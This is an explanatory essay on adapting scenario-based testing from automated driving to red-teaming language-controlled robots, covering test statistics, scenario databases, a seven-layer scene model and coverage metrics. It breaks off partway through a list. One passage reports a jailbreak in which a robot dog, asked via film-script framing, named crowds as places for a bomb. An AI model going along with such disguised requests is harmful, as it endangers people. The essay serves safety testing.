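# Using scenario-based testing from automated driving to red-team language-controlled robots

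## How automated driving is tested, and what language-controlled robots are

Scenario-based testing checks whether an automated vehicle drives safely. Engineers describe traffic situations the vehicle may meet, vary the details of each one, and run the vehicle through the variants, often in simulation. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm so that its makers learn about weaknesses before release. AI companies do this to their chatbots. Some robots now run on the same kind of model as a chatbot and take orders in ordinary language. They are harder to red-team because the harm lies in what the robot does around people. Carmakers have spent about a decade organising tests of machines that move among people. How far their method can organise the red teaming of robots is an open question, and the answer differs for different parts of the method.

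### Why long test drives cannot settle the matter

It is hard to learn whether a vehicle is safe by driving it and counting the accidents, because fatal accidents are rare per mile, even with humans at the wheel. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

A short piece of statistics, the "rule of three", turns that rate into a test distance. Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is the *p* for which

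(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, that is, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

If each mile counts as a trial, showing that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than the US average means bringing 3/*n* down to 1.10 per 100 million, which takes about 273 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND research institute, used the slightly lower rate from 2013 and gave a figure of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to roughly 430 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires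 observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because the distance is too short for a statistically significant result in the areas where it operates, and it does not claim that those miles were free of fatal crashes. The distance is long enough to compare more frequent harms. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Kalra and Paddock expected this, since a few million miles without an injury are enough to show that a vehicle does at least as well as the human injury rate.

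So the mileage argument still holds, but only for rare harms. Even where the miles suffice, they come too late to inform the decision to release a particular software version. Waymo's total accumulated after release and combines many versions. Waymo makes the release decision through a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, add that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose the public to the failures the testers are looking for.

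The derivation also wrongly treats all miles as alike. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, so its record contains almost no information about driving in snow, no matter how many miles Waymo adds in those cities.

### From miles to scenarios

Testers can stage dangerous situations that are too rare to wait for. The best-known early programme built on this idea is PEGASUS, a German project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the project. According to its web page *PEGASUS*, the 17 partners included BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch, and they wanted a common approach to replace each manufacturer's own procedures. The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) puts the budget at 34.5 million euros. The partners worked on a single example, a "motorway chauffeur" that drives while the person behind the wheel does something else, but hands back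 control when it reaches its limits. According to the trade-press article *Project Pegasus*, it covered speeds from 0 to 130 km/h and changed lanes by itself.

The partners collected traffic situations from field tests, driving simulators and accident records, and stored them in a common format in one database. They derived test cases from the database and ran them in simulation, on a test track and in real traffic. The flow chart that Thomas Form presented for the project ends with a risk assessment and a contribution to the safety argument. A successor project, VVM (2023), extended the method from motorways to city traffic, where many more kinds of road users cross paths.

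Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, report the usual distinction between a scene and a scenario. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and goals of those involved. For a robot, a scenario includes the place, the objects and people in it, what they do, and the robot's task.

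Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Level | Motorway | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle | The robot carries hot tea to someone while a child walks about |
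| Logical | Own speed 80–130 km/h; other car 60–120 km/h; gap 5–60 m | Child 0–2 m from the robot's path, walking at 0–1 m/s; mug 50–100% full |
| Concrete | 110 km/h; 85 km/h; 12 m | 0.4 m; 0.6 m/s; 90% full |

People can discuss a functional scenario early in a project, before anyone knows the parameter values. Logical scenarios are part of the technical requirements and have to be machine-readable. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that wrote them for an automated lane-keeping system, based on a UN regulation. Only a concrete scenario can be run, and *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) adds that it becomes a test case only once someone has also stated the expected behaviour. However, the same paper points out that a single logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones.

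The robot column omits the request. A request such as "Bring me my tea" has no minimum or maximum value, and nothing in the motorway column corresponds to it.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work safely, and it limits what testers have to consider. For the motorway chauffeur, it is a type of road and a range of speeds. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats the ODD as one very large scenario, which, like other scenarios, can be described in words or as numerical ranges. The paper identifies a mismatch between the two descriptions as a major source of gaps in specifications. If the words allow "light rain" but the ranges stop at drizzle, the maker has promised to handle weather that the tests don't include.

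Within the ODD, exposure is how often a situation occurs in real use, while coverage is the share of a defined test space that a set of tests has exercised. If a tester divides each of three parameter ranges into ten intervals, the test space has 1,000 cells, and tests that land in 250 of them have a coverage of 25%. The 750 untested cells may contain situations that occur every morning or ones that never occur, so coverage does not measure exposure. In *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, Hungar (2018) accounts for exposure at the end, when he rates each hazard for exposure, criticality (how close the situation comes to an accident) and severity (how bad the accident would be), and adds up the resulting risks.

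The method has five steps. Testers describe the scenarios, measure how much of the test space their tests cover, and measure how dangerous each run was with a criticality metric, such as the time left before a collision. They then search for the concrete scenarios with the worst outcomes. Finally, they confirm the important results on real hardware, because a simulator never matches the world exactly.

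### Robots that take instructions in words

An embodied foundation model is a large model, trained in advance on broad collections of data, that controls a robot. The two main kinds differ in what they output.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement. Early, widely used examples are RT-2 (2023), Octo and OpenVLA (both 2024). *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) writes this as *a* ~ π(· | *x*), where *x* is the model's input at that moment (images, the instruction and readings from the robot's own joints), π is the trained model, and *a* is the action. The "~" means that the model draws the action from a range of likely ones. The robot can therefore move differently when given the same instruction in the same kitchen a second time, so one rollout (a complete run of the robot) proves little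 about how it will behave.

A language-model planner takes a request and a description of the surroundings, in text or images, and produces a list of steps in words or program code, which separate controllers carry out. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of telling a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The model has to interpret that particular room and compose a plan on the spot, whereas older robots matched the situation to a list. Barez and his colleagues also tried to misuse such systems, including a commercial robot dog. The systems refused plainly malicious orders, but the dog was vulnerable to a jailbreak, an input written to get around a model's training to refuse. When the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film script, the dog picked out crowds of people as good places for a bomb.

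Testers can read a planner's output before the robot moves, so they can put thousands of requests to the model on an ordinary computer and judge the plans as text. But a plan that reads as harmless can still cause an injury. Barez notes that pouring from a kettle is the same movement, with the same tilt and flow, whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. "Pour the water" passes any check of the wording, so the controllers that carry out the plan also need physical tests.

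A VLA model doesn't produce a plan that the tester can read, so the tester has to watch rollouts in a simulator or on a real robot, and each one takes time. Lighting and camera position are part of the model's input, so they should be test parameters along with the wording of the instruction. Refusal is also hard to score, because a model whose only output is movement can decline a request only by staying still, which looks much like failing to interpret the instruction.

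An experiment by Tölle and colleagues suggests that testers can infer little about a robot's behavior without watching it. The researchers trained Octo further to play air hockey, using demonstrations in which the expert stayed within safety limits, such as not letting the arm hit the table. The resulting policy broke those limits, and broke them more as training went on. The violations stopped when they added a filter that corrects each command before it reaches the joints. Although the experiment covered only one game on one arm, it shows that safe examples alone don't guarantee a safe robot. The filter worked because engineers could write "do not hit the table" as a formula. Semantic hazards, which follow from what objects are and mean (such as metal in a microwave), are much harder to write that way.

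Developers can also combine the two designs, with a planner that chooses the steps and a VLA model that performs each one. It makes sense to test the plans first and then both models together, because a failure in a rollout could have started in either model.

Barez doubts that experience with self-driving cars helps much with language-controlled robots. He argues that cars work in a mapped and structured world with fixed traffic laws, whereas a kitchen or a hospital room has no equivalent, and that no factory bench test can predict what a model will do with an object it has never encountered. People who test cars would dispute his description of driving; Lambertenghi and colleagues call the driving environment open and largely unconstrained. But Barez is right about the kitchen. Lanes, signals and rules of priority give testers of cars a ready-made list of things to vary, while testers of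 household robots have to draw up that list themselves. Barez concludes that protection should not depend on the model being right. He proposes zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter and a physical emergency brake, both of which also need testing.

### Three things a test can be for

The term "red teaming" covers work with quite different aims, and a result that is useful for one aim can be badly misleading for another.

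Sometimes the aim is to find failures so that engineers can fix them. The tester then chooses scenarios where failure seems likely, and finding one useful failure makes a day of testing worthwhile. Because the scenarios are chosen this way, 40 failures in 100 scenarios doesn't mean that the robot would fail 40% of the time in someone's home.

Estimating how often a robot fails requires the opposite approach. The tests must match exposure, with common situations appearing often and rare ones rarely, so that the rule of three applies as it does to cars. By that rule, 300 rollouts without a failure put the failure rate below 1%. For a robot that performs 50 tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean a failure about every other day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean rollouts, which at two minutes each would keep one robot running nonstop for more than 400 days. These bounds also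 hold only if the observer catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers who use the same rule on drug side effects, raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked whenever a report lists zero events.

Resistance to attack is a third matter. An attacker chooses the input, so averages over normal use are no longer relevant. A robot may refuse 299 harmful requests and carry out the 300th, and the attacker can then keep sending the one that worked. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the unsafe behaviour occurs. This rate covers only the attacks they tried, and a more inventive attacker can quickly raise it.

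Scenario-based testing developed around the first two aims. The PEGASUS scenarios came from field tests, simulators and accident records. Traffic includes careless drivers and bad weather, but none of these sources describes a person who studies the vehicle in order to use it to harm someone.

No project appears to have taken a language-controlled robot through all five steps. Automated-driving researchers have developed each step for traffic, and robotics researchers have tried versions of several, usually one at a time and on different machines. A combined method for robots is therefore a proposal built from tested parts, with the least evidence for how those parts work together.

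## Scenario databases for roads and for robot tasks

Testers of automated vehicles take many of their scenarios from databases. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) name Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and Scenario.center in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. Testers of language-controlled robots need a comparable database. Robotics researchers have built several collections that could contribute to one, but they built them mostly to train robots or compare models, and each lacks something that a driving database has.

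### What goes into a driving database

Some scenarios come from experts, who work out what could go wrong. They can describe a hazard that nobody has recorded yet, but can only guess how often it occurs. Other scenarios come from accident records, which leave out near misses, or from recordings of everyday traffic, which consist mostly of uneventful driving.

Those frequencies come from recordings. If vehicles upload data continuously over many kilometres, analysts can count how often another car cuts in and how large the gap usually is. Each part of a logical scenario's parameter ranges then has a frequency. Op den Camp and de Gelder use these frequencies as the exposure values in a sum of risks like Hungar's, and take the probability of a crash and the likely injuries from simulation.

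Engineers sort the contents of each scene into layers so that different people describe the same street in the same way. An early version had four layers. Researchers in and around PEGASUS extended it to six for motorways, and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) adapted the six to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They compare the model to a board game. The board is made up of the roads with their signs and markings (layer 1), the structures beside the road (layer 2), and temporary changes to either, such as roadworks (layer 3). The pieces are everything that moves or could move (layer 4). Weather and light (layer 5) and digital information (layer 6) affect what happens on the board.

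An object's layer depends partly on whether it changes during the scenario. A tree standing beside the road belongs to layer 2, but it belongs to layer 4 while it is falling, and to layer 3 if it already lies across the lane when the scenario begins. A traffic light's post belongs to layer 1 and its current colour to layer 6. These distinctions save work because a tester can reuse one junction with many different sets of traffic, and someone testing only the motion-planning software can leave out the buildings and the weather.

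Tags make the entries searchable, as long as everyone uses the same terms. The ISO 34503 standard provides a tree of terms for describing an ODD. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) extends part of that tree to 232 concepts, including 55 kinds of road marking and 12 weather conditions, and tests whether vision-language models can recognise them in photographs. A vehicle also needs to recognise such conditions, because it should drive itself only inside its declared ODD and has to notice when it is about to leave.

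A simulator needs a machine-readable file to run a scenario. ASAM, an industry standards association, publishes OpenDRIVE for the fixed road and OpenSCENARIO for what happens on it, a split that matches the boundary between layers 3 and 4. Its OpenODD standard describes the operational design domain. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), OpenODD uses OpenSCENARIO's specialised language so that people and machines can read the same description. In Scenic, a programming language from academic researchers, the tester writes a probability distribution for each property of a scene and the conditions the scene must meet. The software then draws concrete scenes that satisfy them, a procedure that isn't specific to roads.

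### Linking the databases

No single organisation records enough traffic to cover a continent. Yet companies and countries built their databases separately and without common standards, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the European Commission's summary of the SYNERGIES project. An earlier EU project, SUNRISE, had developed a shared "federation layer" through which a tester can search all the databases at once. Each database stays separate and keeps its own format, and its host builds one interface to the layer.

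SYNERGIES is extending that layer. The project runs from June 2024 to May 2027, according to Vicomtech's *Real and synthetic scenarios generated for the development, training, virtual testing*. The European mobility partnership CCAM lists Safety Pool, ADScene and StreetWise among the sources SYNERGIES will connect. A search is supposed to return scenarios with a measure of how completely they cover the requested ODD, and to leave a record that lets others reconstruct the search. An authority could then check how a manufacturer chose its tests.

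Building the software may prove easier than sharing the data. According to CORDIS, one partner had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it could convert 100 hours of a carmaker's driving data into the project's format. More than two years into the project, the invitation to SYNERGIES's *CCAM Co-Creation Workshop* (2026) still asked who should own, share and govern the scenarios. Robot makers will face the same question about recordings made inside people's homes, where the people on film may not own the robot. But robot makers have the advantage that they can still agree on a common description before each company has a large archive in its own format.

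### The six layers in a kitchen, and a seventh

The six layers are a starting point for such a description. The kitchen column below is a proposal that follows the definitions of Scholtes and colleagues as closely as possible for a kitchen.

| Layer | Road | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Network and guidance | Lanes, markings, signs | Floor plan, worktops, areas closed to the robot |
| 2. Fixed structures | Buildings, guardrails | Cupboards, sink, cooker |
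| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, a fallen tree | A drawer left open, a spill on the floor |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians | People and their hands, pets, crockery, knives |
| 5. Environment | Weather, daylight | Lighting, glare, background noise |
| 6. Digital information | Signal states, radio messages | Appliance states, network connection |
| 7. Instruction | (none) | What the user asks for, and in what words |

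On a road, Layer 1 describes both where and how participants can drive, because it includes markings and signs that set rules. Its indoor equivalent, a floor plan, describes only where things are. When a person and a robot arm reach for the same shelf, no marking gives either of them priority, so the tester has to write the rule that the robot is supposed to obey.

The fixed structures of layer 2 are easy to list, but a robot opens and closes them. A drawer that stays open throughout the run is a temporary change and belongs to layer 3. If the robot pulls it open during the run, the drawer's movement belongs to layer 4.

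Layer 4 needs the most extra detail. A car should avoid touching almost everything in this layer, but a robot usually has to pick something up. The tester therefore has to specify properties that no camera can see, such as a mug's weight and the temperature of its contents. People also have to be described in more detail. In a driving scenario, a pedestrian can often be a single moving shape, but a robot arm reaching across a table may stay a safe distance from someone's body and still pass close to their fingers.

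Layer 5 applies to robots with little change because light affects cameras in both settings, but it should also include background noise if the robot takes spoken orders. Layer 6 applies too, because whether a connected oven is on is the same kind of fact as whether a traffic light is red.

The driving model has no place for the instruction. Scholtes and colleagues deliberately exclude goals, values and norms because they want to describe what anyone could physically observe. This works for a car because its task is a route, which a tester can draw on layer 1. A spoken order is also observable, and a typed one could go in layer 6 as digital information, but an order also determines what everything else in the scene is for. A knife on the table is an obstacle if the order is "bring me the mug", but if the order is "bring me the knife", it becomes the load, and the robot will carry its blade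 towards a person. A separate layer for the order lets the tester change it while keeping the scene constant, or vice versa.

None of the seven layers covers the robot, because the model describes the surroundings independently of the system under test. Camera position and gripper type therefore need a separate list.

### What robotics researchers have already collected

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a library of executable robot scenarios. It contains 130 simulated tasks in four suites, built to study how robots learn one task after another. In one suite, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and only the position of the correct bowl differs. The team took sentence patterns from Ego4D, a large collection of annotated videos of everyday activities, and filled them with objects that the simulator could display. For each resulting instruction, they wrote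 a file in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, that lists the objects, the regions where they may start, and the goal as a set of conditions such as In(bowl, drawer).

This structure resembles the three levels of a driving scenario. The instruction is a description in words, the starting regions are ranges, and each rollout begins from one fixed arrangement. The goal is too weak for safety testing, because the simulator ends the run once all the goal's conditions are true. A robot that sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the drawer still succeeds. A high score on these suites is also weak evidence that a robot understands what people tell it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with task numbers, their robots learned just as well, so the sentences had served as labels for the tasks.

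Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) include simulated people in their robot tests in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*. They worked with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics, whose wheeled robots share warehouses and offices with staff. A vision-language model receives a labelled map and a safety requirement, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. It describes a situation in words, assigns a job to each simulated person, and turns each job into a path through numbered points on the map. The procedure goes directly from a functional scenario to a concrete one without defining parameter ranges, so a tester cannot work out what share of the possible situations the results cover. The robot follows a preset route, so the instruction layer is again empty.

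*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives instructions the most careful treatment. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies every change to it by what the change affects. A change is visual if the robot's first camera image would look different, semantic if the instruction is different, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be several of these at once, which gives seven possible combinations, within which the paper defines 22 axes of variation. Asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is purely semantic, while replacing the carrot with a zucchini changes the image, the words and the movement.

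The definitions are useful because they connect the instruction to the other layers. Three older simulation benchmarks that Gao and colleagues compare, FactorWorld, KitchenShift and Colosseum, vary the scene but not the wording of the instruction. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, openly available VLA models often struggled with semantic changes despite being trained on huge amounts of text.

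A tester looking for dangers would have to extend the scheme. Gao and colleagues consider one change at a time, whereas accidents tend to result from a combination, such as poor light and a hand in the way. They score each trial as a success or a failure at the task, so their results don't record near misses. None of their example factors is a person moving near the robot.

For robots, hospital injury reports are the counterpart of crash records. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses reports from NEISS, a US surveillance system that covers about 100 emergency departments. From 338,265 cases in 2023, a language model wrote short scenes with safe and unsafe actions. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the proposed action is to forget the guard. A second part of the collection, which as a whole is named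 ASIMOV, starts from photographs of homes and offices taken by robots or by people wearing cameras. An image generator adds a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and a model then proposes instructions that would be harmless or harmful in that scene. The collection mainly covers semantic hazards, which are rare in traffic data.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version with 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in over 90% of the written scenes. They did worse on the videos. They also did worse at judging how a proposed action would change the danger, with a top score of 74%.

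Such questions remain hard for newer models. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao et al., 2026) tested decisions in 1,092 single scenes and 540 longer sequences. The best comparison model, Claude Opus 5.5, decided correctly in 56.1% of the scenes and 61.5% of the sequences. These lower figures suggest that recognising a hazard described in a paragraph is easier than choosing a safe course of action. They don't mean that models have become worse, because the two benchmarks test different things.

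Hospital reports describe how people hurt themselves with knives, ladders and pills, so they don't cover all the ways a robot can cause harm. A robot can repeat some of those accidents, but it can also crush a finger in its gripper or keep pushing when a person would have felt resistance. Crash records share this limitation only in part. Jindal and colleagues note that reports of accidents caused by physical AI are scarce, and that waiting for more would lead to deaths and injuries.

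### Can a generalist robot have an operational design domain?

A driving database is searchable partly because the ODD tells the tester what to look for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending ODDs to AI in general. She argued that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many possible uses. Regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. In her scheme, a developer describes each deployment under five headings: the application, the people involved, the points at which the system takes in or gives out information, the groups it might treat unfairly, and the assets at stake. Each intended use then gets its own risk assessment. A robot that fetches things in a care home and one that stocks shelves would need separate assessments, even if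 they ran identical software.

One objection to a list of permitted tasks is that it would undercut a generalist robot's selling point, that it will do whatever its owner asks in any home. Driving has a precedent for setting no such limits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO 34503 doesn't require an ODD for vehicles at Level 5, the highest level of automation, because their domain is unlimited. But testers need a limited domain, because no set of tests can cover a known share of an unlimited one.

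A maker can write down a domain even for a generalist robot, because every robot has physical limits, such as how much its arm can lift and which shapes its gripper fits. But the maker cannot assume that the model will stay inside that domain. Jindal and colleagues described such limits to models in words, for example that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The database should therefore also include tests just beyond the boundary, where the right response is to decline.

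Experts do not have to write the whole domain by hand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition *i* gives a new condition *x* a score α*ᵢ*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which falls as *x* gets further from the record. The scores combine as

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*)),

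and *x* counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a set threshold. Two records with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The researchers tried the method on an aviation problem, where conditions are numbers such as altitude. It could describe the lighting and the distances in a kitchen. Instructions don't come as coordinates, so the list of tasks still needs a human author.

### A worked example: fetching a mug

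For example, in one functional scenario, a robot arm fetches a mug from a table for a seated person, whose hand rests near the arm's path and then reaches for the mug. The logical version of this scenario has five parameters, with illustrative numbers.

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between hand and path | 0–40 cm | 8, each 5 cm wide | 4 |
| Delay before the hand moves | 0–2 s after the arm starts | 4, each 0.5 s long | 4 |
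| Mug position | 3 × 3 grid on the table | 9 | 4 |
| Clutter | 0–5 other objects | 6 | 4 |
| Lighting | dim, normal, glaring | 3 | 5 |

In one concrete version, the hand is 7 cm from the path and starts to move after 0.8 seconds, the mug stands at the back left among three other objects, and the light is dim. The arm should never touch the hand, and it should deliver the mug if it can do so safely. Everything else stays fixed, including the table, the empty mug and the instruction "Please bring me the mug."

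The bins combine into 8 × 4 × 9 × 6 × 3 = 5,184 cells. At two minutes per run, one robot would need about a week to try each cell once. The table still covers only a small part of what could happen in a kitchen. Four of the five parameters come from layer 4, and the instruction doesn't vary.

The scheme of Gao and colleagues includes mug position, clutter and lighting, but it omits the two parameters that make the scenario dangerous, both of which describe the hand.

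### Nobody knows how often the hand is there

This table is enough for a tester to look for failures. To estimate how often the robot would touch someone in real use, the tester must also know how often each cell occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both have worked correctly, but neither result is right for Germany, where the ratio of about four cats to three dogs gives 90.7%.

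With the mug, the spread can be much wider. Suppose the arm touches the hand in 4% of runs when the gap is under 10 cm, and in 0.1% of runs otherwise. A tester who runs all eight gap bins equally often will measure a contact rate of about 1.1%. The same robot's true rate is about 2% if the gap is under 10 cm in half of all fetches, but 0.14%, roughly a fifteenth as high, if it is that small in one fetch in a hundred.

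Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the ODD. Listing a frequency for every cell of the mug scenario would take 5,184 numbers. His method needs only the frequency of each parameter value, which takes 8 + 4 + 9 + 6 + 3 = 30 numbers, and a description of how the parameters depend on each other. For example, a cluttered table may leave less room between hand and mug. An algorithm works out the cell frequencies from these inputs, and the tester draws test cases from the resulting distribution. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains.

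For a kitchen, the collections described above lack even the 30 numbers. LIBERO's tasks come from common household activities, but the suites don't give their frequencies. NEISS does count injuries, but Sermanet and colleagues and Jindal and colleagues both rebalanced the injury types so that rare ones would get enough attention. Rebalancing is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it removes the frequencies. The original hospital counts would not be enough either, because they show how many people cut themselves, and calculating a rate also requires the number of times people picked up a knife without incident. Khlaaf's framework rates each hazard by its probability and severity, but she leaves open how to determine the probability.

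Carmakers could measure exposure before they had automated cars to sell, because human drivers were already meeting the same traffic in cars that could record it. Household robots have no equivalent source of data. Video of people in kitchens can show how often two people reach for the same mug, but it can't show the gap in the mug scenario, which is the distance to the path of a particular robot arm. People may also keep their hands further away from a machine, or become careless once they are used to it. Trials in a few volunteers' homes would give a first estimate. For rare situations, makers will probably have to wait for data from robots they have already sold.

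## Measuring how much of the test space has been covered

Testers can track which cells of a test space their runs have reached even when they don't know how often each cell occurs in real use. They can use this record to choose where to test next. Makers also use it to argue that they have tested enough, but it supports that claim much less well. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*, and none described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. The experts look at coverage figures, but some also rely on engineering experience, and time and money limit how much they test.

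Coverage is hard to measure partly because the term can refer to several different calculations. The same set of runs can score 100% on one and less than 7% on another.

### Single parameters, pairs and full combinations

The simplest calculation treats each parameter separately. For a parameter *j*,

*C*(*j*) = (bins of *j* that at least one run used) / (all bins of *j*).

In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) average this score over five parameters. They ran the autopilot of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, 1,024 times. They varied the vehicle's speed (7 bins), the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the starting distance (9) and when the pedestrian or cyclist appears (6). Their runs used every bin of every parameter, so the average is 100%, which they describe as a comprehensive exploration of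 the parameter space.

The joint space has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 cells, so 1,024 runs could cover at most 6.8% of them. Half of the runs involved only vehicles, and pedestrian speed doesn't apply to those, so 3.4% is a more realistic ceiling. Nine well-chosen runs would have been enough for the score of 100%, because each run uses one bin of every parameter and no parameter has more than nine bins. Chandra Shekar and Arab don't report joint coverage. They report testing 87% of the "critical" combinations, such as a high speed with little time left before a collision, but they don't list them or say how many there are.

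Joint coverage is the share of all cells that the runs have reached. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines it without bins. The volume of the test space is the product of the lengths of all the parameter ranges, multiplied by the number of options for each parameter that has no continuous range, and

*C*(joint) = (volume that testers have verified as safe) / (volume of the whole space).

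A single run tests one point in the test space, which has no volume, so to verify a volume, testers need a reason to believe that a safe result also holds for nearby values. Sorting runs into bins makes this assumption implicitly, because a run with a gap of 7 cm between hand and path counts for every gap from 5 to 10 cm.

Joint coverage is usually too expensive, so testers often settle for combinations of a few parameters at a time. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* found this "N-wise" coverage in several studies. For pairs,

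*C*(pairs) = (pairs of bins that occur together in at least one run) / (all possible pairs of bins from different parameters).

The mug scenario has parameters with 8, 4, 9, 6 and 3 bins, which form 347 pairs. Each run covers ten pairs, but covering them all takes at least 72 runs, because the gap and the mug's position alone have 8 × 9 = 72 combinations and each run uses only one. The table gives the corresponding minimum for other standards, and shows how the minimums change if the tester adds twenty wordings of the request as a sixth parameter. A real plan may need somewhat more runs than the minimum for the pairs and triples.

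| What the runs must include | Minimum runs | Minimum with 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Every bin | 9 | 20 |
| Every pair of bins | 72 | 180 |
| Every triple of bins | 432 | 1,440 |
| Every cell | 5,184 | 103,680 |

At two minutes per run, 72 runs take less than two and a half hours, while 103,680 would take one robot 144 days. Including the wordings multiplies the full space by twenty but the minimum number of runs needed to cover all pairs by only two and a half, which makes covering pairs attractive for robots that take instructions.

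Cutting the number of runs can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The gap, the hand's delay and the lighting have 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations, so a plan with 72 runs misses at least 24 of them. One of those could be a nearby hand moving early in poor light. Twenty wordings are also a tiny sample of the ways to ask for a mug, and choosing them well is a separate problem.

### Categories and conditions from recorded traffic

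A grid of bins works for one logical scenario. A real motorway contains cut-ins, overtaking and traffic jams, which have different parameters and don't fit into one grid. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, therefore count scenarios by category, such as "cut-in", and by tag. A tag marks a condition that matters in the ODD, such as a type of road or a truck nearby. If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of recorded scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, then

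Coverage(*n*) = [sum of min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) over all tags and categories] / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories).

The tester chooses *n*, the number of examples wanted for each combination. Taking the minimum prevents thousands of examples of a common situation from making up for the absence of a rare one.

The researchers tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. With *n* = 10, coverage is 100%. With *n* = 100, their published counts give 96.6%, because nine of the 180 combinations have fewer than 100 examples. The rarest combination, with 12 examples, is a vehicle changing lanes with another one behind it while some other vehicle nearby moves to the right. A tester would especially want to see two vehicles changing lanes at once, so the table of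 counts is more useful than the score because it shows that these examples are scarce.

For robots, *n* should be high, because a VLA model can pass a single run by luck. If the arm touches the hand in 4% of runs in a cell, the tester needs 74 runs there for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

Tag coverage takes the list of categories for granted. De Gelder and colleagues check the list against the recordings with three further measures:

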